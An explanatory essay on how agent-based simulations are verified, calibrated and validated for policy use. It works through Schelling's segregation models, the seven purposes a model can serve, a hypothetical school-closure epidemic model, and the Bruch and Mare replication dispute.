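# Validity and justified conclusions in agent-based simulation of policy questions

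## Agent-based models and the policy questions put to them

An agent-based model is a computer model in which many separate agents follow rules and interact. An analyst runs the model to find the overall outcome. The agents may represent people, households, firms, animals or states. An epidemic model, for instance, contains a list of simulated people, each with an age, a home and a state of health, and a rule for what happens when an infected person meets a healthy one. The size and timing of the epidemic result from these meetings, since no line of the program describes the epidemic as a whole.

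Furtado (2023), in *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool*, lists applications of agent-based models in ecology, health care, land use, military tactics and many other fields. The models appeal to policy analysts because real societies allow few experiments. A city cannot both adopt a housing rule and go without it over the same ten years, but an analyst can run a simulated city both ways in an afternoon. How much the analyst can learn about the actual city from the comparison depends a good deal on the question the analyst set out to answer. The actual city, or whatever part of the real world the analyst wants to learn about, is usually called the *target system*.

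### The parts of a model

In *Agent-Based Modelling*, Shoukat and Moghadas (2020), who model infectious disease, name three components of an agent-based model. The *agents* are bundles of stored values, such as age, location and infection status. The *environment* is the space that connects them, such as a grid of squares, a network of acquaintances or a street map. The *rules* determine what an agent does, given its own state and its surroundings. Many rules take the form "if this, then that", but a rule can also contain a learning algorithm. A model also needs *parameters*, the numbers that an analyst sets before running it, such as the chance that one contact passes on the disease.

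Most models also need *random draws*. If the chance of infection is 5 per cent per contact, the program decides whether each contact causes an infection by drawing a number from a generator, whose output looks random but follows a fixed formula. The generator starts from a *seed*. The program repeats the same history exactly unless the seed or the parameters change. A *run* is one such history, from the starting state to the stopping point. Any single run may be a fluke, so analysts make a set of runs with different seeds and report the spread of outcomes. According to Shoukat and Moghadas, no formula gives the number of runs needed, and the usual practice is to add runs until the average and the variance stabilise.

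In symbols, write Xₜ for the complete list of every agent's state at step t. Then

Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, α, ξₜ)

where F bundles together all the rules, α stands for the parameters and ξₜ for the random draws at that step. A run applies F over and over. What the analyst finally reports is usually a summary, yₜ = h(Xₜ), such as the number of people infected.

The notation does not show the order in which agents take their turns, a modelling choice that is easy to overlook. If agents act one after another, each faces a world that the previous one has changed, and Shoukat and Moghadas warn that a different order may produce vastly different results. Some modellers shuffle the order at every step, while others have all agents respond to the same snapshot of the world.

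### Schelling's stars and zeros

Furtado's short history of agent-based modelling starts with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who worked by hand in the 1930s. Introductions usually use a later model, which the American economist Thomas Schelling also worked out by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling asked what kinds of separation can arise when individuals consider the colour of their neighbours in choosing where to live. He left out organised discrimination and income differences, but did not claim that they matter less.

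Schelling's simplest version is a line of 70 symbols, 35 stars and 35 zeros, in random order. A symbol's neighbourhood is the four nearest symbols on each side. He labels a symbol "discontent" when fewer than half of its neighbours match it, and this threshold is the parameter of most interest. Discontent symbols take turns from left to right. Each moves to the nearest gap where half its new neighbours would match it, and the others shift to make room. The rule takes no account of how other symbols will move later.

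The line begins like this, with stars printed as plus signs:

0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 + …

The star in second place moves first. So close to the end of the line it has only five neighbours, the zero on its left and the four symbols on its right, and just one of the five is a star. It has to go. The first gap to its right would give it two stars among six neighbours, the second gap two among seven, and each of the next three gaps three among eight. After passing six symbols it comes to a gap with two stars among the four places on the left and two among the four on the right. Four out of eight meets the demand exactly, so it stops there:

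0 0 0 0 + + 0 + + 0 0 + …

Each move changes both the neighbourhood a symbol leaves and the one it joins, so it can make contented symbols discontent or discontented ones content. In Schelling's line, 26 of the 70 symbols were discontent at the start. After one round of moves eight were newly discontent, and after a second none were. The line then consisted of six solid blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 symbols. On average, 81.5 per cent of a symbol's neighbours were of its own kind, although the rule required only 50 per cent, and 30 symbols had no neighbour of the other kind.

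Schelling then used a board of 13 by 16 squares, with 138 counters and the remaining squares empty. A counter's neighbourhood was now the eight surrounding squares. The threshold was again one-half, so a counter with fewer than half like neighbours moved to the nearest vacant square where at least half were like it. In the random starting layout, zeros had on average 53 per cent like neighbours and stars 46 per cent. When the moves ended, the averages were about 83 and 80 per cent. Moving the counters in a different order from the same layout gave roughly 90 per cent, so the exact figure depends on the order of moves, but both runs produced marked separation.

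Segregation rises more than proportionally with the share of like neighbours that counters demand. When they demanded about one-third, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, which Schelling calls slight segregation. When they demanded one-half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. He attributes the steep rise to three effects that compound. A higher demand makes more counters discontent at the start, leads each counter that moves to settle among more of its own kind, and displaces more counters that had been content.

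NetLogo, a programming platform for agent-based models, includes a version of Schelling's model in which agents that demand 30 per cent like neighbours end up with 70 per cent on average. Schelling got 60 per cent (a ratio of 1.5 to 1) on his board for a similar demand. Differences in the board, the share of empty squares or the rule for choosing a new square could each account for the gap. "Schelling's model" refers to a family of set-ups, and each figure applies to the set-up that produced it. None of the figures comes from an actual city, and using them to draw conclusions about one requires a separate argument.

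### Equations, equilibria and simulated agents

The same paper contains a second model, which Schelling solved with curves on a graph. A single neighbourhood has fixed boundaries, and each resident stays as long as the ratio of the other colour to his own does not exceed his personal limit. Take 100 whites whose limits fall evenly from two blacks per white down to none. If the most tolerant W of them live there, they will all stay so long as the number of blacks is no greater than

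B = 2W(1 − W/100).

Fifty whites will live with 50 blacks, and 75 whites with 37.5. A second curve of the same form gives the number of whites that a population of 50 blacks will accept. Comparing the two curves shows which mixtures grow and which shrink. Some mixtures satisfy everyone present, but they attract newcomers who change the ratio, and the minority then leaves until none remain. Only all-white and all-black neighborhoods are stable. If the limits instead start at five to one and each group numbers 100, a mixture of 80 and 80 is also stable (5 × 80 × 0.2 = 80).

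The curves cover every starting mixture, which no number of runs can quite do, but the model leaves out a lot of detail. Residents have only a ratio for the whole area, with no next-door neighbours. The standard equations for epidemics make a similar trade-off, since they give everyone in a category such as "susceptible" the same characteristics. According to Shoukat and Moghadas, equations start from relations among the quantities an observer would measure, whereas an agent-based model produces those relations as output.

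Solving a game for its equilibrium is different again. The game theorist lists the players, their options and their payoffs, then looks for a resting point, which is a combination of choices where no player gains by being the only one to change. This need not show which resting point a population would reach, or whether it would reach any in the time that matters to a policy. In Schelling's line of stars and zeros, strict alternation satisfies every demand and is therefore a resting point, as are alternating pairs and alternating blocks of any size from five up. Schelling could not have learned from this that a random line ends up in blocks of about twelve, so he had to move the symbols to find out.

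Analysts therefore tend to choose an agent-based model when they suspect that local contact, feedback or differences between individuals drive the result. Srbljinović and Škunca (2003), in *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes*, add that agents can act on limited knowledge, and that society can also influence individuals, because people notice patterns in it and respond to them. For example, a resident might hear that a district is "changing" and sell their home. They also warn that nobody can tell how a simulation will behave by inspecting its rules, and that when there are many parameters it is hard to distinguish a meaningful result from a by-product of one particular setting. Analysts can also combine the two approaches by solving a simplified version with equations and then running simulations to see what changes when the agents differ.

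### Seven purposes

A council that has paid for a model will want to know whether it is any good. For Edmonds and colleagues (2019), in *Different Modelling Purposes*, that depends on what the model is for. They distinguish seven purposes, and they hold that a model built for one of them needs fresh justification before anyone uses it for another. Suppose the council is worried about the separation of two groups in the city's housing. It could bring a modeller any of these questions:

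| Purpose | What the model does | The council's question |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Reliably anticipates data the modeller does not yet have, closely enough to be useful | What share of districts will house almost entirely one group in five years? |
| Explanation | Traces a possible causal chain from plausible mechanisms to data already observed | Why did the eastern districts separate when incomes there were converging? |
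| Description | Represents what is important in one observed case | How do landlords, letting agents and tenants in this district deal with one another? |
| Theoretical exploration | Maps how a set of mechanisms behaves under many conditions | Over what range of preferences and vacancy rates does sorting set in? |
| Illustration | Makes an idea clear through an example | Could strong separation arise although no resident wants it? |
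| Analogy | Offers an informal way of thinking about something else | Might school enrolment tip in the way neighbourhoods do? |
| Social interaction | Helps a group to build or compare its understanding of a problem | On what do tenants, landlords and planners actually disagree? |

Prediction, explanation and description all relate a model to observations, and prediction is the hardest of the three. Edmonds and colleagues do not count matching figures the modeller had already seen as prediction. A model can help explain a phenomenon that it cannot predict. Their example is a simulation of Bali's water temples by the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and a collaborator. Balinese farmers coordinate irrigation through agreements that religious practice enforces. The simulation helped show how the temples regulate water use, but it did not predict that such temples would arise elsewhere.

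The remaining purposes concern ideas or communication. Edmonds and colleagues class Schelling's model as an illustration that served as a counterexample to the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. They class Robert Axelrod's computer contest between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an analogy. In each round of that game, each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *An Objective-Based Perspective on Assessment of Model-Supported Policy Processes* (Yücel and van Daalen, 2009) describes a case from Bhutan in which the purpose was social interaction. To get villages in a dispute over water to negotiate, researchers had them play a role-playing game, swapping roles at one point, and built a simulation from the results.

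A model's subject matter is a poor guide to its purpose. Yücel and van Daalen compare two epidemic models that look much alike. Researchers used EpiSimS to understand how disease spreads through households and social networks, and used the other, a model of influenza, to identify policies that would contain an epidemic. Yücel and van Daalen call the influenza model "advisory" and think models of that type are very likely the most common in policy work.

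Yet the list of seven purposes does not include answering the advisory question, "what would happen if we did this?" An analyst who answers it has to adopt one of the seven and should tell the client which one. For example, an estimate of how many infections closing schools will prevent next winter is a prediction. A single simulated case in which closing schools backfires is an illustration, and an official would be wrong to read it as a forecast.

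### Verification, calibration and validation

Researchers in this area use terms inconsistently. Shoukat and Moghadas, for example, count checking code as part of validation, and Furtado reports that the literature has no full consensus on the terms. The most useful convention separates three activities.

*Verification* means checking that the program does what the model's description specifies. For Schelling's line, a programmer might confirm that the program counts five neighbours, not eight, for the star in second place.

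*Calibration* means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches observed data. An analyst could adjust the demand for like neighbours until the simulated share equals the share in a city's census.

*Validation* means testing the model against evidence about its target system, for instance by comparing the simulated moves with records of which households moved and when. The evidence required depends on the model's purpose. Furtado explains that a model intended for prediction has to match data that were not used to build or calibrate it, while a model intended to give stakeholders a common ground for discussion may serve that purpose without reproducing any data.

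## A valid model and a justified conclusion

In Belfrage and colleagues (2024), *[In]Credible Models*, a team of modellers uses an imaginary agent-based model to answer whether a city should close its schools during a new epidemic. The agents have separate networks of contacts for family, school or work, and friends. Each also has a store of "social satisfaction" that runs down without company, and an agent that becomes too lonely may break the rules. In the story, closing the schools slows the disease somewhat, but the benefit disappears if lonely children meet elsewhere.

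Suppose the modellers report that they have validated the model and that closing the schools will prevent a fifth of infections. The first statement is about a program and some tests, so it doesn't guarantee the second, which is about a city, though the officials could easily think it does. A conclusion about the city is *justified* when the model and the other evidence together are strong enough to support it as stated. How much validation helps to justify a conclusion depends partly on what "valid" describes, and researchers disagree about this.

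### What "valid" describes

The most ambitious view is that a valid model corresponds to its target system. In 1986 the US Department of Energy, which was assessing Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) quotes this definition and argues that nobody can establish this correspondence for an open system.

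A system is open, in their sense, when something outside the description can change the outcome. Their example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete, but it would be odd to call it false. Models of natural systems are incomplete in many similar ways. Their parameters come from patchy measurements, often made at a much smaller scale than the model's, and those measurements rest on further assumptions. When the output disagrees with observation, the modellers know that something is wrong but may not be able to tell what. Agreement is hardly more informative, since different models can produce the same output and two errors within one model can cancel out. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is affirming the consequent, the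 same fallacy as concluding that it must be raining because the person is at home revising the paper.

They hold that a good match *confirms* a model to some degree but never proves it. They accept that the same is true of every general claim about the natural world. So their argument rules out certainty but does not help an official choose between a good model and a bad one.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replies that validation means showing that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, under stated conditions. This need not involve certainty, and the theory inside the model remains provisional. For example, an ecologist might require a model to estimate the algae in a lake to within 20 per cent of the measured amount in nine summers out of ten.

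The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that even "confirming the model" is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false as a description, because they simplified it on purpose. If a good match counted in favour of the model in general, users would also trust outputs that the simplifications make unreliable. She proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is *adequate for a purpose*, which she defines in two ways. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, where the type covers who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might have a model that is adequate for predicting, over 48 hours, whether the sea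 will exceed a danger level at certain places on the coast, provided they use their usual method and the climate is like today's.

The same model can therefore be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate researchers excluded some models in a large international set, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

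In a note, Oreskes and her co-authors object to an early version of this view because calling a model adequate for showing compliance with a regulation leaves open whether the regulation is adequate. That is fair, but the objection is to the standard, which people can debate once it is written down. A more serious difficulty is that a city can follow only one of the policies it is comparing, whereas forecasters can check a storm-surge model against many storms. Parker recommends indirect tests in such cases. Evaluators look at how the model performs on other problems and allow for the differences, which she admits can be hard to judge. The view also presumes that whoever tests the model knows what it is for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool of evaluation when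 one group generates the data and another uses them. The same concern applies to policy models, which also pass from one group to another.

A third tradition, from the study of experiments, treats validity as a property of inferences. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, insist that a design or method is never valid in itself. A randomised trial may support a sound inference about a drug, but the same design supports a much worse one if many of the sicker patients drop out of one group. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the people testing it. The taps were correct, but it was a mistake to infer from them that the horse could do arithmetic. Belfrage and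 colleagues adopt this view of validity for agent-based models.

We will use separate terms for two of these ideas. A model is *valid for a purpose* if the evidence indicates that it is good enough for one stated use. A conclusion drawn using the model is *justified* or *unjustified*.

### The step from model to policy

Parker discusses a study of water policy in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. The researchers wanted a fast model for comparing policies up to the end of the century. They checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins, and compared its results with those of more complex models. They also asked experts and local interest groups whether simulated floods responded plausibly to changes in the dikes. The model did well on these checks, and the researchers concluded that it was fit for its purpose. Parker points out that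 they did not explain why doing well on those particular checks was sufficient.

An explanation would be an argument with premises. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel describe a tradition in causal research that calls a causal claim "credible" when it follows deductively from openly stated assumptions. For the schools, the argument might run:

1. The model passed certain tests.
2. The question about closing schools lies within the range that the tests covered.
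3. The features of the model that drive its answer are among those that the tests checked.
4. No rival model that passes the same tests gives a different answer.

Therefore, closing the schools will prevent about a fifth of infections.

Read literally, premise 4 is almost enough to establish the conclusion on its own. A perfect description of the city would pass any fair test, so it is one of the rivals, and if every rival gives the same answer, that answer is correct. But nobody can examine every possible model, so in practice an analyst can say only that no rival run so far gives a different answer. Premises 2 and 3 are reasons to expect the unexamined rivals to agree as well. The strength of the argument is therefore a matter of degree, and any of its premises can fail.

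Sometimes a model that appears to have passed a test has not really been tested. Hydrologists often fit a groundwater model to one part of their data and then compare it with the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the match is typically poor, and the modellers then adjust the parameters again. They have then used the second part of the data for calibration too, so it no longer tests the model. Rykiel complains of modellers who promise a comparison with field data but don't say how close the match has to be, so that no result would count as a failure. An apparent failure can also mislead. Rykiel mentions a team that spent two months re-analysing a model before finding that they had misinterpreted the data.

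The question may also lie outside the range of conditions in which the model was tested. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with what later happened. The forecasts were inaccurate in all five. In several cases, the modellers had calibrated on short records that missed much of the natural variation. This problem is especially likely with policy questions, because a new policy is often meant to bring about conditions the system has not been in before. If the modellers fitted the epidemic model only to weeks when the schools were open, they have not tested it on a week when the schools were shut.

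The same model can illustrate a failure of premise 3. Suppose it reproduces the case counts from those weeks almost perfectly. Children had plenty of company at the time, so the model rarely used its rule for what a lonely child does. The match would have been just as good with the opposite rule. But once the schools close, that rule determines whether the closure works in the model. Data from the summer holidays would help a little, though families travel in summer and nobody is telling children to keep apart.

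Geologists once pointed to similarities between the animals of Africa and South America as evidence that the continents had drifted apart. Land bridges that had since disappeared would explain the similarities equally well, but the two rival theories differ on whether the Atlantic is getting wider.

An analyst who cannot defend one of the premises may still be able to defend a weaker conclusion. Parker similarly suggests that evidence may show a climate model can reveal possibilities worth taking seriously, even if it does not show that the model can predict warming to within a given margin. For the schools, the claim that closing them could backfire if lonely children gather elsewhere requires much less support than the claim that closing them will prevent a fifth of infections. The officials may find the weaker claim useful because they can learn from it what to watch for.

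### When validity and justification come apart

A model is valid only for some purpose, so the purpose has to stay fixed while comparing validity with justification. Take it to be forecasting an overall figure for the target system, such as the infections in a city, the fish in a sea or the degree of segregation in a town. All four combinations are then possible:

| | Justified conclusion | Unjustified conclusion |
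|---|---|---|
| Model valid for forecasting the overall figure | The city should prepare for about 400 infections next week if nothing changes | The north of the city needs a mobile clinic more than the south |
| Model not valid for forecasting the overall figure | People who would accept an even mix can still end up living apart | The cod stock can withstand this level of fishing |

The clinic is a case of a good model in the wrong job. Say the model forecasts 300 infections in the north and 100 in the south, and the actual numbers are 100 and 300. The total is 400 either way, so the forecast for the city is perfect and the ranking is upside down. In general, if e₁, e₂, … are the errors in each district, a test on the total checks only that

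e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ ≈ 0.

With ten districts, that is one equation in ten unknowns. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the total, and Parker expressly allows that a model may be adequate for prediction because its large errors cancel. But someone using the model to decide where to park the clinic would send it to the wrong end of the city.

Schelling's line of stars and zeros is the opposite case. It could not forecast segregation anywhere, since no town consists of residents in a row who take turns to move. But it does refute the claim that people content with an even mix can *never* end up in separate blocks, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cases. The model is valid for that purpose, but this does not make it valid for forecasting. Nor does it refute an official who says only that such sorting cannot happen in *this* town because there are hardly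 any empty homes. In Schelling's line, a symbol always has somewhere to move because the others shift along to make room.

Belfrage and colleagues recount a real case in which a fishery model greatly overstated how fast North Atlantic cod would reproduce. People wrongly judged the model credible, and the resulting over-fishing brought the stock close to collapse.

The table does not show whether the conclusions are true. Suppose the epidemic modellers assume that children pass on the disease twice as readily as they really do, and also enter class sizes that are half the real ones. The two mistakes cancel, and closing the schools does prevent a fifth of infections, as the model predicted. The modellers were right, but they had no good reason to be confident. In Parker's terms, the model was adequate in that instance but may well be inadequate in the context. If a colleague later corrects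 only the class sizes, the model will overstate the effect of closing schools. One success is therefore weak evidence of reliability, so Parker looks for a sample of uses and considers whether they were easy ones. A team can also do everything well, reach a justified conclusion and still be wrong, for instance because a new variant of the disease arrives a week later.

### Units, treatments, outcomes and settings

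An analyst can easily find out what closing the schools does in the simulated city by making many runs with the closure and many without, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. Belfrage and colleagues count this control as a strength of simulation, and it lets the analyst rank policies by their effects inside the model. They add that modellers have a duty to tell clients why the simulated ranking might not hold in the actual city.

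A scheme from research on experiments is useful for finding such reasons. Shadish and colleagues divide a study into units, treatments, observations and settings, and ask whether a causal relationship found in the study would hold if any of these were different. Belfrage and co-authors apply the scheme to simulations, with "outcomes" in place of observations. For the schools it might look like this:

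| | In the simulation | In the city | A possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Agents with networks for family, school or work, and friends | Pupils, parents, teachers and everyone they meet | Grandparents look after children whose schools are shut |
| Treatments | The program deletes every contact at school | An order that schools carry out with exceptions | Some pupils stay in supervised classes |
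| Outcomes | Every infection | Positive tests | Fewer people take a test once schools stop offering them |
| Settings | A city with no other measures in force | A city in January, with offices closing too | Parents at home change whom children meet |

The treatment row deserves more attention than it usually gets. A program can close all the schools at once, but an actual order goes through several layers of administration, and, as Belfrage and colleagues note, many people along the way affect what is done. If a third of pupils remain in supervised classes, the analyst cannot reduce the simulated effect by a third, because the size of an epidemic does not change in proportion to the number of contacts. A few contacts more or less can make a great difference near the point where an outbreak starts to die out, but may make very little elsewhere. The modellers would have to simulate the order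 as schools are likely to carry it out.

The row for outcomes can mislead anyone who checks the forecast afterwards. If schools had been testing their pupils, closing the schools would reduce positive tests even if it prevented no infections. The officials would see the fall that the modellers had predicted and might well conclude that the policy had worked.

A mismatch matters only if the effect of the policy depends on the thing that differs. Leaving out the agents' shoe sizes, for example, is not usually a problem. Modellers cannot use a simulation to test whether the effect depends on a factor the simulation omits, so they need evidence from elsewhere, such as records of who looked after the children during an earlier closure.

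### Being believed

Officials will not act on a model they do not believe. Simulation researchers call such belief *credibility*, which differs from the credibility of causal claims that Esterling and colleagues describe. In one definition that Belfrage and co-authors collect, a model is credible if the decision-maker and other key staff accept it as "correct". Another refers to people's willingness to base decisions on the model. Rykiel defines credibility as enough belief in a model's validity to justify using it, and regards it as a subjective judgement. NASA instead measures a simulation's credibility by the uncertainty in its results.

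Belfrage and colleagues define credibility as "a measure of confidence in the model's inferential capability". They are not quite consistent about how it relates to validity. Early in the paper they accept that a well-validated model can lack credibility and that an invalid one can have it, but later they write that sufficient validation implies credibility. The earlier statement fits their definition better, because confidence belongs to the people who use a model, and people can be badly informed. Officials may therefore reject a model that would have served them well, which the literature calls the *model builder's risk*. They may also rely on a model they should have rejected, as happened with the cod, which is called the *model user's risk*.

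Some things make a model more credible without adding much evidence. Rykiel remarks that certain ecological models seem reasonable to experts because they are old and widely used. Belfrage and co-authors suspect that people fall back on shortcuts when a model is too complicated to follow, particularly in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They also describe a test in which experts try to tell which reports in a shuffled pile come from the real system and which from the simulation. If the experts cannot, the simulation's reports are realistic. That is some evidence in its favour, but the reports might look equally realistic with the wrong rule for lonely children. Yücel and van Daalen warn that clients or colleagues may not accept the results of a policy study even if it is good. Because people's trust in a model can differ from its merit, it helps to have independent assessors accredit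 the model before anyone uses it.

### If only inferences can be valid

A follower of Shadish and colleagues might object that there is no real distinction between a valid model and a justified conclusion. If only inferences can be valid, then the phrase "valid model" is imprecise, and a valid inference about closing schools is the same thing as a justified conclusion about it.

Whether this is right depends on what they mean by validity, and they are not clear about it. *What is validity in social science*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2020), points out that they first define validity as the approximate truth of an inference and then explain it as the extent to which the evidence supports the inference. They also use "inference" and "knowledge claim" interchangeably, although an inference is a step from one claim to another. Schwitzgebel proposes that validity belongs to claims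 and is "nothing but a fancy word for truth". He argues that social scientists call a measure valid when it measures what it should, not when they merely have good reason to trust it.

If validity means truth, it is still clearly distinct from justification. The modellers whose two mistakes cancelled out reached a valid conclusion without justification, while the team surprised by a new variant was justified in its conclusion even though it was not valid.

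If validity means support by evidence, the objection is correct about any single inference. But a modelling study contains at least two inferences, one from the test results to the model's fitness for some use and another from the model's output to a claim about the policy. In the clinic case, the evidence supports trusting the model's next citywide total but not its ranking of the districts. Rykiel similarly separates whether a model is acceptable for its intended use from how much confidence to place in inferences about the real system.

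The objector could still close the gap by defining the model's purpose as "to give the correct answer about closing this city's schools". A model that was adequate in context for that purpose would very probably give the correct answer, and anyone who knew it was adequate would be justified in believing the answer. But adequacy for this purpose is much harder to establish. The modellers have matched case counts from weeks when the schools were open. To argue from that match to adequacy for the new purpose, they would have to defend the same premises about range, driving features and rivals.

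## Tests of a model: correct code and fit to data

The argument for closing the schools began with the premise that the model had passed certain tests. The first is verification, which checks the program against its description before anyone compares the model with the city. If the program doesn't do what its developers think it does, they will misread any later results.

### Errors and artefacts

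In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) distinguish two ways developers misunderstand their own models. One is an *error*, a difference between the model and what its developer believes it to be. For instance, a programmer may intend every agent to take a turn but write a loop that misses some. Identifying an error requires knowing what the developer intended, since a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if its developer wanted it to do that.

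Some errors come from the way computers do arithmetic. Most machines store decimal fractions only approximately, and they calculate 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as a number very slightly below zero. Suppose a simulated household has savings of 0.6, spends 0.4 and then 0.2, and a rule evicts any household whose savings are negative. The household should have nothing left and keep its home, but the program evicts it. If many households do the same, the modeller may report a wave of evictions caused entirely by rounding.

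An *artefact* is harder to find, because the program does what the developer intends. The developer is mistaken about which assumption produces the result. Galán and colleagues distinguish *core* assumptions, which matter for the model's purpose, from *accessory* assumptions, which developers add only because the program cannot run without them. A result that appears on a grid of square cells but disappears on a grid of hexagons is an artefact if the developer thought the shape of the cells was irrelevant.

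The order of updating can have the same effect. Suppose two neighbours disagree, and each follows the rule "adopt your neighbour's opinion". If they act in turn, the first copies the second and they agree from then on. If they update simultaneously, they swap opinions at every step and never agree. A modeller who happened to use simultaneous updating might conclude that imitation sustains disagreement.

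A model's result can also depend on how it treats ties. If the two types in Schelling's line strictly alternate, the agents away from the ends stay where they are only because they accept having exactly half their neighbours like themselves. If they required more than half, they would all want to move. Yet a theory of how people choose neighbourhoods is unlikely to specify how to treat exact ties.

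Developers can look for artefacts by changing the accessory assumptions and checking whether the result survives. Once they know that an assumption affects the result, it no longer produces an artefact in Galán and colleagues' sense, because nobody is mistaken about its effect. To look for errors, they can run the program on different platforms or rewrite it in another language. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, quoted by Galán and colleagues, found that confirming that a model was correctly programmed was often much more work than programming it.

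A program that passes verification implements the model its developers intended. That model may still represent the city poorly, and a program with a minor error may be good enough for some purposes.

### Independent replication

Developers who misunderstood something when writing a program may misunderstand it again when checking it. In an *independent replication*, other people write a new program from the published description and compare its output with the published results. If the results match, a coding error is unlikely, because both teams would have had to make mistakes with the same effect.

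If two programs for the same model disagree, the fault may lie in either program or in the model's description. Galán and colleagues note that an academic paper usually describes a formal model, often in exact arithmetic, while the results come from a computer's approximation of it. Descriptions also leave out details that turn out to matter.

A dispute about Schelling's work shows how much replication can uncover. Schelling's agents treat a neighbourhood where 45 per cent of the residents are like them as no better than one with 25 per cent, and they are equally happy with any share from 50 per cent up. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, asked whether segregation depends on this threshold. They simulated a city of 250,000 homes, 15 per cent of them vacant, with equal numbers of black and white agents. At each step the program picks one agent at random,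 and the agent chooses among its present home and all the vacant ones. In the general form of the model, the probability that it chooses home j is

P(j) = exp(βF(qⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(βF(qₖ))

where qⱼ is the share of like neighbours around home j and F converts that share into attractiveness. With a threshold, F is 1 if at least half the neighbours are alike and 0 otherwise. With a linear preference, F(q) = q, so each additional like neighbour makes a home slightly more attractive. The number β determines how much attractiveness counts relative to chance. At β = 0 the agent picks a home at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the most attractive.

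Bruch and Mare measured segregation by the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix as the city and 1 when no district contains both groups. The simulated city started at 0. After a million steps, it was highly segregated if agents had threshold preferences, but the index levelled off at about 0.1 if their preferences were linear. They reported similarly low figures for linear preferences at much higher values of β. Surveys in Detroit, Los Angeles and Boston suggested that people respond to gradual differences between neighbourhoods. In the article, which won three prizes, Bruch and Mare therefore concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain how segregated American cities are.

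Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, reprogrammed the model twice, with different programmers and different languages. The two versions gave matching results, but these differed from the results in Bruch and Mare's article. At β = 1, linear preferences did lead to an integrated city. At β = 55, where chance hardly matters, they led to more segregation than thresholds did after the same million steps. At every β of 2 or more, both kinds of preference produced at least what Bruch and Mare had called an intermediate level of segregation.

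The original article presented β = 1 as a minor variation on Schelling's model. Van de Rijt and colleagues calculated that, at this value, an agent with a threshold chooses an unsatisfactory home with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27, or about once in four moves, when half of the available homes are satisfactory.

Their two programs could still have shared a misreading of the article, so they also checked the result with algebra. They used a simplified city with two neighbourhoods, which Bruch and Mare had introduced in an appendix. Let m be the share of the first neighbourhood's residents who are black, and let the second neighbourhood be its mirror image. With linear preferences,

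mₜ₊₁ = exp(βmₜ) / [exp(βmₜ) + exp(β(1 − mₜ))].

If the model starts from complete separation (m = 1) with β = 1, the share falls to 0.73, then 0.61, then 0.56, and keeps falling towards an even mix. With β = 3, it falls to 0.95, then 0.94, then 0.93, and stays there. An even mix is the only resting point when β is below 2, and it becomes unstable when β is above 2.

In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) acknowledged an error in their code and withdrew their findings for higher values of β. They accepted that linear preferences can produce segregation, and that realistic preferences, estimated from the Detroit survey, can produce a lot of it. They also released the corrected program with software for testing it.

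Bruch and Mare maintained that the shape of preferences matters, since thresholds still produce more segregation than linear preferences when β is below 5. They also argued that one of their critics' findings was an artefact of stopping the simulation after one million steps. At β = 55, the city with linear preferences reached its maximum segregation after about three million steps, while the city with thresholds was still catching up many millions of steps later. The critics, they argued, had therefore mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in outcome. But that limit came from Bruch and Mare's original article. They had chosen it to save computing time and had said that the model was not yet at equilibrium. Van de Rijt and colleagues had kept it to make their results comparable.

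The two teams also disagreed about agents who *prefer* mixed neighbourhoods. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such agents can end up segregated if their preferences are strong. In their model, a neighbourhood's attractiveness was 1 if it was evenly mixed, ¼ if everyone there belonged to the agent's own group, and 0 if no one did. They admit that the ¼ is arbitrary and that the result disappears as it is reduced towards zero. Bruch and Mare object that only an exactly even mix fully satisfies these agents, so a single new arrival makes the neighbourhood less attractive to them. In the Detroit survey, at least 85 per cent of black respondents were willing to live in neighbourhoods that ranged from 29 to 86 per cent white. When Bruch and Mare gave both groups the black respondents' preferences, the index of dissimilarity was only about 0.1. Checking the code cannot show which of these preferences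 is realistic, so the modellers need evidence about how people choose homes.

### Choosing the parameters

Calibration brings in data to set the parameters. A common method is to choose a few summary statistics, such as the average share of like neighbours, and look for the parameter values that bring the model closest to them. The analyst minimises

J(θ) = Σₖ wₖ [sₖ − s̄ₖ(θ)]²

where θ stands for the parameter values, sₖ is the observed value of statistic k, and s̄ₖ(θ) is its average over many runs with those values. The weights wₖ are needed because the statistics may have different units and some may be more reliable than others.

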